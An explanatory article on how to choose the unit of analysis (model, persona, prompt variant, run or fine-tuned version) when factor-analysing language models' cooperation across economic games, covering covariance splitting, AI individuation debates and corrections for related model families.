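# Units of Analysis in Factor Analyses of AI Agents' Social Behavior

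## What factor analysis needs, and why an AI system has no obvious individual

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying traits behind many correlated measurements. Psychologists developed it to study differences among people. If people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic and puzzles, the method can summarize the pattern as one unobserved variable, a factor, on which people differ. Personality psychology relies heavily on the method, and the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) rest on analyses of this kind.

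Researchers have recently applied factor analysis to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, partly to study their social behavior. Some economists and psychologists propose that humans have a "cooperative phenotype", a trait that makes cooperation in one economic game predict cooperation in others, and AI systems could have a similar trait. To test this, a researcher needs a population of individuals who differ from one another. Human populations meet this requirement so easily that textbooks hardly discuss it.

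### The data matrix and the games

A factor analysis starts from a table, the data matrix, with one individual per row and one measured behavior per column. For social behavior the columns often come from economic games, in which the players' choices decide how much money or how many points each receives. Five games matter here:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect; defecting pays a player more whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.
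- In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, including those who gave nothing.
- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another player who has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or rejects it, and after a rejection neither receives anything.
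- In the trust game, one player sends part of an endowment to another, the experimenter multiplies the amount (usually by three), and the receiver decides how much to send back.

One game can fill more than one column, since sending and returning in the trust game are separate behaviors.

Suppose five individuals, A to E, play three of these games many times over. The numbers are invented.

| Individual | Prisoner's dilemma: % of rounds cooperating | Public goods: % contributed | Dictator: % given away |
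|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Individuals who cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma also tend to contribute more to the common pot. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures this tendency. The distances from the mean are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 in the prisoner's dilemma column, where the mean is 50, and −10, −20, 10, 0 and 20 in the public goods column, where the mean is 40. Multiplying the distances row by row and adding the products gives 1,600. If the two columns were perfectly correlated, the sum would be 2,000, so the correlation is 1,600 divided by 2,000, or 0.80. Dictator giving correlates at 0.70 with each of the other two games.

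Every step of this calculation uses differences between rows. If all five individuals had contributed 40 percent, the distances in that column would all be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

### From correlations to a factor

The common factor model explains the correlations by supposing that the behaviors share a cause. In matrix form, the model is x = Λf + ε, where x is one individual's scores (with each column rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1) and f is that individual's position on the factor or factors. The matrix Λ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each behavior depends on each factor. The term ε is the part of each score that the factors do not explain. The model assumes that these unexplained parts are unrelated to the factors and to one another.

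With a single factor, those assumptions imply that the correlation between two games equals the product of their loadings. In the invented table, the loadings of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game therefore multiply to 0.80, and each of them multiplied by the dictator game's loading gives 0.70. Solving these three equations gives loadings of 0.89 for both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.78 for the dictator game.

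A behavior's communality is the share of its variance that the factors account for. With one factor, it is the square of the loading; with several, it is the sum of the squared loadings. In the example, the communalities are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.61. The remaining 39 percent of the variance in dictator giving is noise or something peculiar to that game. Averaged over the three games, the factor explains 74 percent of the variance. But three equations in three unknowns normally have an exact solution, so the good fit here is not evidence of a common cause, and testing for one requires more columns.

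For larger tables, software works with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures the variance along one of several independent directions in the data, and they sum to the number of columns. The example has eigenvalues of 2.47, 0.33 and 0.20. The largest is 82 percent of the total, more than the 74 percent above, because the ordinary correlation matrix also counts the variance unique to each game. If the analyst replaces the ones on the matrix's diagonal with the communalities, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 2.21, which is 74 percent of 3. Published figures for "variance explained" may use either method.

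With more than one factor, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well, so analysts usually rotate the loadings until each behavior loads strongly on few factors. Rotation leaves the communalities unchanged. The analyst then names each factor after the behaviors that load most strongly on it. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, followed this procedure with a table in which each row was one of 80 language models and each column was a feature of how agents built on those models acted and wrote in recorded tasks. They also computed factor scores, which estimate each model's position on each factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored among the highest on a factor they named "planful" and among the lowest on one they named "responsible". The "responsible" factor reflects words such as "we" and "please".

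Chance alone produces correlations in small tables. Two columns of five random numbers have a correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative, about one time in ten. Parallel analysis guards against this by comparing the eigenvalues of the real table with those of random tables of the same size and keeping only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. Zhao and colleagues simulated 500 random tables and kept a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeded the 95th percentile of the matching random eigenvalues.

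A researcher who finds a factor in two populations will want to know whether it is the same factor. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the two columns of loadings, x and y, by the cosine of the angle between them:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

*Revised network loadings* applies a convention in which congruence values from 0.85 up to 0.95 mean fair similarity and values of 0.95 or more mean good similarity. Other proposed cutoffs range from 0.80 to 0.95 and are mostly rules of thumb, according to *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*.

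The coefficient ignores the overall size of the loadings. If a second population had loadings of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70 on the three games, its factor would match the one above at 0.98. The coefficient can also be high for factors that differ. Loadings of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10 describe a factor with almost no connection to dictator giving, yet they still reach 0.89, because short lists of loadings with the same sign nearly always point in roughly the same direction. The coefficient distinguishes factors better when the lists are longer and more varied. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) compared factors across three language models on 19 traits, using 0.85 as the threshold for a match. Random data reached only 0.58 at the 95th percentile.

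### Why the row is hard to fill

A person who plays the prisoner's dilemma in the morning and the dictator game in the afternoon is the same individual throughout, with one history that no experimenter can reset. Each person is therefore the obvious choice for a row of data in a factor analysis, but a language model has no equally obvious unit.

Here, a model is one set of weights (the numbers fixed by training) that a developer released under a name and version. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. As Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of such systems, the software then either takes the most probable fragment or draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. Anyone with access can run the model millions of times from the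 same starting point. No run contains information from another unless the software passes text between them.

The same weights can also produce answers in almost any persona. A sentence at the top of the prompt describing a pensioner or a ruthless trader changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Changes that should be irrelevant can also affect the answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, suspected that rewording a questionnaire prompt has this effect, so they wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's wording, the task instruction, the question and the symbols for the answer options. Ye and colleagues cite this sensitivity to prompts and settings as one reason to doubt that the usual assumption of stable traits holds for language models.

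Further training changes the weights themselves. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on just 50 example answers per trait, most of the runs measurably shifted the intended trait. The new weights are nearly the same as the old ones, and the weights alone don't show whether the result is a second individual or the first one after an experience.

### Five candidates for the row

A row of data could represent any of at least five things. The table gives an invented row for each, using the same three games and a fictitious model M.

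| Unit | What fills the row | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct model | Model M, average of 200 plays of each game | 62 | 48 | 30 |
| Persona | Model M with a prompt describing a vegan who works in marketing | 81 | 66 | 44 |
| Prompt variant | Model M with payoffs in euros instead of points | 57 | 52 | 27 |
| Run | Model M, a single conversation that includes one play of each game | 100 | 50 | 50 |
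| Fine-tuned version | Model M after further training on 50 generous answers | 93 | 71 | 49 |

Zhao and colleagues used the distinct model as their unit of analysis. Each cell of their table holds one model's average over many recorded tasks, which reduces thousands of observations to 80 rows. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives a smaller example of the same step, in which a researcher who averages 20 runs of a model has 20 observations but only one unit to analyze. This unit can also change over time. Lin points out that commercial providers update models silently, so the same name may refer to a different system months later.

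When each row of the data represents a persona, the individual is the combination of a model and that persona. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) calls the profile in the prompt the "synthetic persona" and the model together with that profile the "synthetic respondent." The same profile given to another model makes another respondent. A prompt variant has no persona and changes only how the task is presented, so a table of prompt variants records how one model's behavior changes with wording or format.

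Runs pose a problem that the other four do not. Suppose a researcher asks model M for its prisoner's dilemma choice in 100 fresh conversations, and for its dictator choice in 100 others. Nothing links a particular answer in one batch to a particular answer in the other, so the expected correlation is zero whatever the model is like. A run can fill a row only when one conversation contains all the games. The model's earlier answers are then part of the input for later ones, so a correlation may reflect consistency with those answers instead of a lasting disposition. Personas and prompt variants avoid this problem because the researcher can repeat the same one in a fresh conversation for every game.

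Hunter and colleagues built populations from altered versions of a single model. They did this for three models, collecting between 73 and 89 versions of each, and analyzed each population separately. Every version had been pushed toward or away from some trait. Each row in their data is one version, and the columns are its changes on 19 traits. One row might be Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, after training on cooperative answers. The populations mix two kinds of unit, because some versions had been trained further, while others kept the original weights and had an instruction or a few examples in the prompt.

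Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population in which each response comes from a new member. They found that earlier work had not settled the question, and they tried both approaches.

When they took each model as an individual, they compared its tendency to agree with questionnaire statements with that of 1,015,342 people who had answered online. That comparison needs only one respondent per model, but factor analysis needs more, because correlations can't be calculated from a single row of data. For that part of the study they therefore turned to the population view and gave each model 100 short personas. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, but at all three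 settings most questions drew the same answer every time, which left too little variation for factor analysis. To get some variation without a persona, they fixed the answer to the first of the 60 questions in advance and had the model complete the other 59 in the same conversation.

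## Choosing the unit from the claim to be tested

The claim a researcher wants to test determines which of the five kinds of row to use, and claims that sound alike can need different tables. "Models that cooperate in one game cooperate in others" is a claim about differences among models. It holds if the models that put the most into the common pot also give the most away as dictators, so testing it requires many models, with one row for each.

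The claim "this model's cooperation rises and falls together across games" concerns one model under changing circumstances. If raising the stakes or rewording the instructions makes the model more generous in one game, the same change should make it more generous in the others. The table for testing this claim covers one model and has one row for each occasion. An occasion is any set of circumstances the researcher can hold fixed across all the games, such as a prompt variant or a single conversation containing every game.

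Either claim can be true while the other is false. Psychologists often illustrate this with typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

### Splitting the covariance

The two claims correspond to two parts of one quantity, the covariance. This is the average product of two columns' distances from their means, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Let x and y be a model's scores in two games on one occasion. Each score is the model's own long-run average plus that occasion's deviation from it, so x = a + u and y = b + v. Within every model the deviations average zero, which means that they cannot correlate with the averages, and the covariance over all rows splits into two parts:

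Cov(x, y) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(u, v)

The between-model covariance, Cov(a, b), depends only on the models' averages. The within-model covariance, Cov(u, v), is the mean of the covariances inside each model. Variances split the same way.

Suppose that many models repeatedly play the public goods game and the dictator game in the same conversation. The numbers are again invented. Models that are generous on average in one game tend to be generous in the other, so the between-model covariance is +0.6. Within a conversation, however, a model that has just contributed a lot to the public good gives less in the dictator game, and the within-model covariance is −0.5. All variances, between and within models, are 1.

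| Rows compared | Variance in each game | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Within models | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| All conversations pooled | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The two games are strongly positively correlated across models and strongly negatively correlated within each model. A researcher who pooled every conversation from every model into one table would find a correlation of only 0.05 and would wrongly conclude that the games have almost nothing in common.

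The pooled correlation also depends on which models the researcher includes, so its sign can change even if no model behaves differently in a conversation. If a share s of the variance in both games lies between models, the pooled correlation is s times the between-model correlation plus (1 − s) times the within-model correlation. In the example, s is 0.5. A more varied selection of models with s at 0.8 would give 0.38, and a more uniform one with s at 0.2 would give −0.28.

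Averaging each model's conversations removes most of the within-model part. With n conversations per model, the averages have a covariance of 0.6 − 0.5/n and a variance of 1 + 1/n. The correlation among model averages is therefore 0.42 with five conversations per model, 0.55 with 20, and 0.59 with 200. Zhao and colleagues reduce the within-model part by averaging over many recorded tasks. To test the claim about a single model, the researcher instead subtracts each model's average from its rows, which leaves only the deviations.

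### Between people and within a person

Psychologists met this problem long before language models. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell, who helped found factor-analytic personality research, drew the possible data as a box, later named the data box, whose three edges were persons, tests and occasions. Each factor analysis uses one slice of it. Cattell's R-technique correlates tests across many persons on one occasion, as in the studies behind the Big Five. P-technique correlates tests across many occasions for one person, which Cattell and two colleagues tried in 1947.

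The claim about models calls for R-technique, with models in place of persons, and the claim about one model calls for P-technique. A language model's data box has more dimensions than a person's, because persona, prompt variant, run and further training can all vary. Researchers can also combine these freely. They can put any persona in any model's prompt, for example, although they could not give one person another's upbringing.

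Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, examined what a factor from an R-technique study permits a researcher to conclude. They argued that it supports causal claims about differences between people and leaves open what happens inside any one of them. Extraversion may explain why Ann goes to more parties than Bob, without Ann's party-going and talkativeness rising and falling together from week to week. They distinguished three possibilities:

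- A trait is locally homogeneous if the same factor structure holds inside each person as between people.
- It is locally heterogeneous if the structure inside a person is different, and perhaps different for each person.
- It is locally irrelevant if the trait does not vary inside a person at all.

Cooperation in the invented example is locally heterogeneous. The GPT models that Sühr and colleagues tested without personas came close to local irrelevance because their answers hardly varied.

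Peter Molenaar gave the general condition, ergodicity, in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004). A process is ergodic if following one individual for long enough gives the same statistics as observing many individuals at one moment. This requires that the same statistical model describes every individual (homogeneity) and that means, variances and covariances stay constant over time (stationarity). Molenaar argued that psychological processes hardly ever meet both conditions, so researchers cannot assume that a structure found between people also holds within a person.

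Language models come closer than people to stationarity. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined asking a Mr. Brown the same question repeatedly and washing his brain after each answer. Opening a fresh conversation with a model has this effect, as long as the developer does not replace the model in the meantime. Ergodicity also requires homogeneity. In a fully ergodic population, every model would have the same long-run average, so there would be no differences between averages to correlate. A factor found among long-run averages is therefore evidence that the models are not ergodic, and the researcher has to test separately whether it also holds within individual models.

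Multilevel factor analysis handles both structures together. Bengt Muthén described the method in *Multilevel Covariance Structure Analysis* (1994). It extends the common factor model by giving each level its own factors and loadings:

x = μ + Λ_B f_B + ε_B + Λ_W f_W + ε_W

The terms with a B take one value per model, those with a W take a new value on every occasion, and μ contains the overall means. The two levels may have different loadings and even different numbers of factors. If the two games in the example have loadings of equal size within each level, both load at 0.77 on the between-model factor, and they load at 0.71 and −0.71 on the within-model factor. An analyst might call the between-model factor "generosity" and the within-model factor a trade-off between the two games.

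The method does not increase the number of models, and counting the conversations as independent evidence about models is pseudo-replication. The usual version also assumes that all models share the same within-model loadings. Researchers can sample a language model on thousands of occasions, so they can check this assumption by factoring each model separately, much as Hunter and colleagues did with their three populations of altered models.

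### Weights, running instance or character

So far "this model" has meant a set of weights, on the assumption that the weights have the cooperative disposition. Philosophers disagree about this. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the question as one of individuation, meaning which processes and outputs of a language model belong to the same mind, if any do. A factor analysis of cooperation requires only behavior, not a mind, but it still raises the question of which entity the behavior belongs to.

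In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit (2025) compares AI individuality to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. A logger would count each trunk as an individual, while a geneticist would count the whole grove as one. Kulveit lists several candidates for the AI individual, including a single conversation, the model, the model family, the character, and a loose collective of all current systems.

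Treating the weights as the individual is probably the most common habit in AI safety, according to Kulveit. The best argument for it is that all of a model's conversations share the same weights, which remain when a conversation ends. Beckmann and Butlin favor other candidates but concede that it is strange for minds to begin and end with bursts of activity while the underlying machinery persists.

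Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from David Chalmers. A model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. Only the last objection matters much to a factor analyst, who can treat it as a question of how much a model's behavior varies across contexts. Even if this within-model variation is large, a table of models still contains differences to analyze, provided the models' averages differ reliably.

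In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) defends a particular form of the running instance as the candidate unit. He proposes a virtual entity tied to the conversation rather than a physical machine, because one conversation may pass through servers in several states and one chip may process many conversations at once. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which a customer can fill and empty reliably even though many machines implement it. Chalmers calls the entity a thread: a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the one before. A thread can continue through a switch of models partway through the conversation.

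Beckmann and Butlin think that the same individual does not continue after a change of model, because a conversation involves more than its transcript. As a model processes text, it stores internal representations of each word fragment and uses them to predict the next. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, an older open model, the prediction at the 101st fragment draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of these representations resemble intentions. Asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", Claude had "rabbit" active internally before it started writing the line. A different model that took over partway through would have only the visible words and might choose another rhyme.

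If they are right, the individual is one model's part in one conversation, and the natural row of data for it is a run that contains all the games. A conversation in which a product routes some messages to a fast model and others to a slower one would then contain several individuals. If the individual is instead Chalmers's thread, the conversation would be a single row.

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Congdon raises a problem for treating the thread as the individual. Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to a language model, meaning that one can interpret its behavior as that of a believer. Congdon replies that one instruction to play a villain immediately inverts the quasi-beliefs, even though the conversation history continues. If a prompt can reverse everything that made the entity recognizable, perhaps the individual is the character rather than the thread.

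The argument for using characters as the unit is that consistent behavior is found at the level of the character. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that a model can return to and that an observer can read as a character with broadly consistent values. They cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each role's internal activations. The researchers then used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to reduce the differences among the roles to a few dimensions. They analyzed each model separately, with one row of data per role. Explaining 70 percent of the variance took four components in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

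In a further test by Lu and colleagues, questions about Qwen's own experience gradually moved the model away from its usual assistant character until it claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then edited the stored representations of its earlier replies without changing the transcript. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always said it was a ghost in the machine, and the edited model always said it was a language model. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary. But if a model's character can drift within a conversation, the last game in a long test session may measure a different character from the first, and the row of data then mixes the two.

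Beckmann and Butlin offer two versions of the character view. On the instance-persona view, an individual is the stretch of a conversation during which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, an individual spans all the conversations in which a given model adopts the same persona. The objection to the model-persona view is that these conversations share no memories, so beliefs in one can contradict beliefs in another. The view also requires personas to be distinct regions of the model's internal space instead of points on a continuum, and the evidence for that is partial.

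A broader objection to both versions is that people survive changes of personality. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, and the standard view is that he remained one person.

The same character may appear in different models. Kulveit expects that a developer with enough data could fine-tune a different model into a decent copy of an existing character. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, distinguishes a character from whatever bears it, much as an experienced listener can recognize a solo as typical of David Gilmour even if someone else is playing. On this view, several bearers may share a character, and one bearer may change character. Loi proposes to test whether people can recognize Claude's character in unfamiliar text, without its name or favorite phrases, but has not run the test. A factor analyst who adopts this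 distinction can treat character and model as separate dimensions of the data box. By giving the same set of characters to several models, the researcher can estimate how much of the variation in cooperation is associated with character and how much with model.

The dispute over what counts as an individual also affects the columns, which hold the measured behaviors. Kulveit notes that game theory's results depend on who the players are, and suggests trying a sword fight between one's own two hands, with a toothpick in each. A real fight is hard to stage because each hand has too much information about the other. A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one model raises the same doubt. If the weights are the individual, the model is playing against itself, and its cooperation may not measure how it treats a stranger. A study of cooperation should therefore specify the opponent as carefully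 as it specifies the rows.

A researcher can run a factor analysis without resolving any of this. Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal by Jones and colleagues to count language models at different levels for different purposes, which suits statistics well. In the most common kind of study, the candidate units coincide. On the persona selection account, training makes a helpful assistant the default character, so a plain prompt samples both the weights and that character. Problems arise when a researcher collects one kind of row and draws a conclusion about another. The persona study by Sühr and colleagues could easily be misread this way. The answers of its 100 personas did not fall into the clean five-factor pattern of human samples in any of the three models tested. That result concerns variation among characters within each model. It does not establish whether models such as GPT-4 and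 Llama 2 differ from each other along human-like dimensions, because testing that would take far more than three models.

### Claims and their units

The table pairs six claims about cooperation with the rows that can test them. In every case the columns are the games.

| Claim | Unit in each row | What a common factor would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that cooperate in one game cooperate in others | Distinct model, averaged over many runs and prompts | Some models are more cooperative than others across games | Whether any one model's cooperation moves together when circumstances change |
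| One model's cooperation rises and falls together across games | Prompt variant of that model | Changes in wording or framing shift several games at once | Whether other models respond in the same way, or are more cooperative overall |
| Within a conversation, generosity in one game goes with generosity in the next | Run that contains all the games | Choices within a conversation hang together | Whether the cause is a disposition or consistency with earlier answers |
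| The characters that a model can play differ in cooperativeness | Persona, within one model | The model plays some characters as more cooperative in every game | Whether the model differs from other models, and whether people who fit the descriptions behave that way |
| Training that raises cooperation in one game raises it in others | Fine-tuned version of one model | Training moves several games together | Whether separately developed models differ along the same dimension |
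| A character is equally cooperative whichever model plays it | Persona, averaged over several models | Differences among characters extend across games after averaging over models | Whether each character scores alike in every model, which requires comparing the models one by one |

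## Distinct models as the units

"Models that cooperate in one game cooperate in others" is a claim about a population, so testing it requires deciding which models belong to that population and how to sample from it. Psychologists recruit from a population that exists before the study begins and changes slowly. There is no complete list of language models, and companies release new ones every few weeks and withdraw old ones. Models from rival companies have also often been trained on the same text.

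### The sampling frame

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws units. For language models, it usually consists of the models the researcher can reach through a paid interface. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) uses questionnaire answers from 50 models, collected through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' models. The 50 models come from 16 developers, with 19 of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as the subjects of an intelligence test, with 14 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) as its parts. Open leaderboards list far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 349 models from one leaderboard, though many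 models on such lists are further-trained copies of a few base models.

These sampling frames represent different populations: the commercial assistants of one year, the history of the field, and whatever people have made from open weights. None is a random sample. A researcher who tests nearly every assistant on sale has nearly a census, so the correlation among those models is exact for that group, apart from measurement error. Standard errors matter when the claim extends to future models. Using them this way assumes that next year's models come from the same pool as this year's, which is doubtful when developers change their training methods between generations.

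The range of models sampled also affects the factors. An old, weak model may misread the payoffs in every game and play almost at random, so a table that mixes it with current models can produce a "cooperation" factor that mostly measures whether a model understood the rules. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, warns of the same effect in ability tests, where benchmarks that span many years correlate more highly because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A researcher can restrict the sample to one year's releases or subtract from each column the part that release date predicts. But if newer models really are more cooperative, the subtraction removes part of the trait along with the confound.

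### Versions, settings and size ladders

Model catalogs list many closely related models under separate names. The 50 models studied by Plisiecki and colleagues include three successive versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some related models are almost duplicates. Kim and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a related Llama model that also processes images, and found that when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Including two such models as separate rows of data adds little information beyond including one.

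Many current models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how long the model works through a problem. The weights are the same at every setting, so the settings are conditions under which one model acts and belong in one row. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of ability tests, merged the settings by keeping each model's highest score. That suits ability, since the highest score is the best evidence of what a model can do. Cooperation has no best score, and keeping the highest contribution to the common pot would inflate the scores of models with many settings, because the largest of four noisy numbers tends to exceed a single one. Averaging over settings avoids this problem, as does using the developer's default for every model, which is also the setting most users encounter.

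A size ladder is a set of small, medium and large models that a developer releases under one name. Each size has its own weights, so it counts as a separate model. But the sizes usually share training data, and developers often train the smaller models on the outputs of the larger ones (distillation). A researcher can keep one model per ladder, chosen by a rule set before seeing the results, such as taking the largest of each generation, or keep them all and account for their relationship in the analysis.

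### How alike models are

Model families are related to one another too. Most developers pretrain their models on overlapping portions of the public web, then turn them into assistants with similar post-training methods, such as rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Some also train on text from other companies' models.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time" and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, with the highest score for DeepSeek-V3 and a model from Alibaba. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic text as possible causes, but the companies keep their training details secret.

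Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are too weak a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had similarity scores above about 0.7, near the bottom of the range for different models. Same-request pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some excess similarity remained. Neither study included a human baseline, so it is unknown whether people would give more varied answers.

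Shared wrong answers are cleaner evidence that models are related than shared correct answers, because two competent models will agree on correct answers whether or not they are related. On the 349-model leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figure was 60 percent against 33. Models from the same company agreed more, but accuracy had a larger effect on the second leaderboard, where a shared company added about 2 percentage points of agreement and raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 13. A sampling frame that contains only the leading models will therefore tend to produce rows that resemble one another, even if different companies made the models.

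Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such figures into an effective sample size, the number of independent units that would carry as much information as the related units at hand. For n models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the formula is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 language-inference questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while nine independent voters would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labeling, made the same calculation for 21 judge configurations and found them equivalent to 2.6 independent voters. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them.

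These figures measure how much a majority vote gains from more voters, not the number of rows in a factor analysis. A bias that all voters share makes the vote less accurate. Factor analysis uses only the differences between rows, so a tendency to cooperate that all models share does not affect the result, and the remaining differences can still be independent.

Uneven relatedness does reduce the evidence. Suppose that the sample consists of families of m models each, and that members of a family correlate at ρ₁ in one game and ρ₂ in another, relative to the whole sample. For testing whether the two games are correlated, n models are then worth roughly

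n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

If 50 models come from ten families of five, and the within-family correlation is 0.5 in both games, the sample size is divided by 2, so the sample is equivalent to about 25 independent models. If the correlations are 0.8, it is equivalent to about 14. The calculation requires correlations from the games themselves, and error correlations on exam questions are a poor guide to them.

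### Related species and related cultures

Biologists faced this problem when they compared traits across species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) noted that species are not statistically independent because they share ancestors, so ordinary correlation tests overstate significance.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: % cooperating | Public goods: % contributed |
|---|---|---|
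| A1 | 30 | 44 |
| A2 | 34 | 40 |
| B1 | 70 | 64 |
| B2 | 74 | 60 |

The two games correlate at 0.96 across the four models. But within each family, the more cooperative model contributes less, so the positive correlation comes entirely from the single difference between family A and family B. Any two families that differ in both games will produce a correlation, positive or negative.

Felsenstein replaced the species with differences between them, called independent contrasts. The method assumes that a trait drifts by random steps (Brownian motion), so the expected squared difference between two relatives grows in proportion to the time since they split. The analyst subtracts one sibling's trait value from the other's, estimates their ancestor's value as a weighted average of the two, and repeats this with neighboring ancestors up to the root. For four models, this produces three differences,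 and the analyst divides each by its expected size to get the contrasts.

Suppose that each model lies one unit of time from its family's ancestor and each ancestor lies 12 units from the common root. In both families, the contrast between siblings is −4 in the first game and +4 in the second. The contrast between the families is −40 in the first game and −20 in the second. The researcher divides each contrast by its expected size, which is √2 for siblings and 5 for families (the square root of 25, which is the 24 units between the two ancestors plus 1 for the uncertainty in estimating them). Correlating the scaled contrasts without subtracting their means gives 0.32, whereas the ordinary correlation between the two games is 0.96. A researcher could calculate every correlation between games this way and factor-analyze the result.

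Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented correlations between customs across many societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had arrived at their customs independently. Societies can copy customs from neighbors or inherit them from a shared ancestor culture. George Murdock later grouped some 1,200 peoples into about 200 provinces of related cultures, and he and Douglas White drew on these provinces to build a standard sample of 186 societies. The equivalent for AI is to sample one model per family. If each developer counts as a family, the 50 models above would reduce to 16 rows.

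In *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) compare the two remedies for related languages. They argue that balanced sampling discards most of the data and never achieves independence, whereas tree-based methods keep all the data. A compromise is to give each language family its own baseline in the statistical model. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), these baselines capture only part of the shared ancestry because they ignore the branches within a family.

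The relationships among language models are hard to represent as a family tree. *PhyloLM* (2024) used tools from genetics to reconstruct the genealogy of models, and it recovered the tree perfectly for five models from the French company Mistral, whose true relationships are public. But because ancestral models do not die out, they can appear in the data alongside their descendants. Mistral 7B belongs at a fork in the tree, but the software drew it as a leaf beside its own descendants. Distillation also passes traits between models from different companies, as contact does between languages. *Looking forward* (2025) describes attempts to add such horizontal transmission to family trees of human languages.

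Researchers can also infer how models are related from their behavior, as Bradley (2024) did in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* by building a taxonomy from models' correlated errors. A taxonomy used to correct for relatedness should come from tasks other than the games under study, because a correction based on the games would remove some of the similarity the researcher wants to explain. The taxonomy may also group models by ability instead of descent, because accuracy strongly predicts shared errors.

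Until better family trees of models exist, researchers can use cruder checks, such as repeating the analysis with each developer left out in turn, or resampling whole developers instead of single models when calculating uncertainty. Parallel analysis also needs adjusting. Its random tables normally have independent rows, which makes the threshold for keeping a factor too low when the models are related. The simulated rows should have the same family structure as the real ones.

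### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

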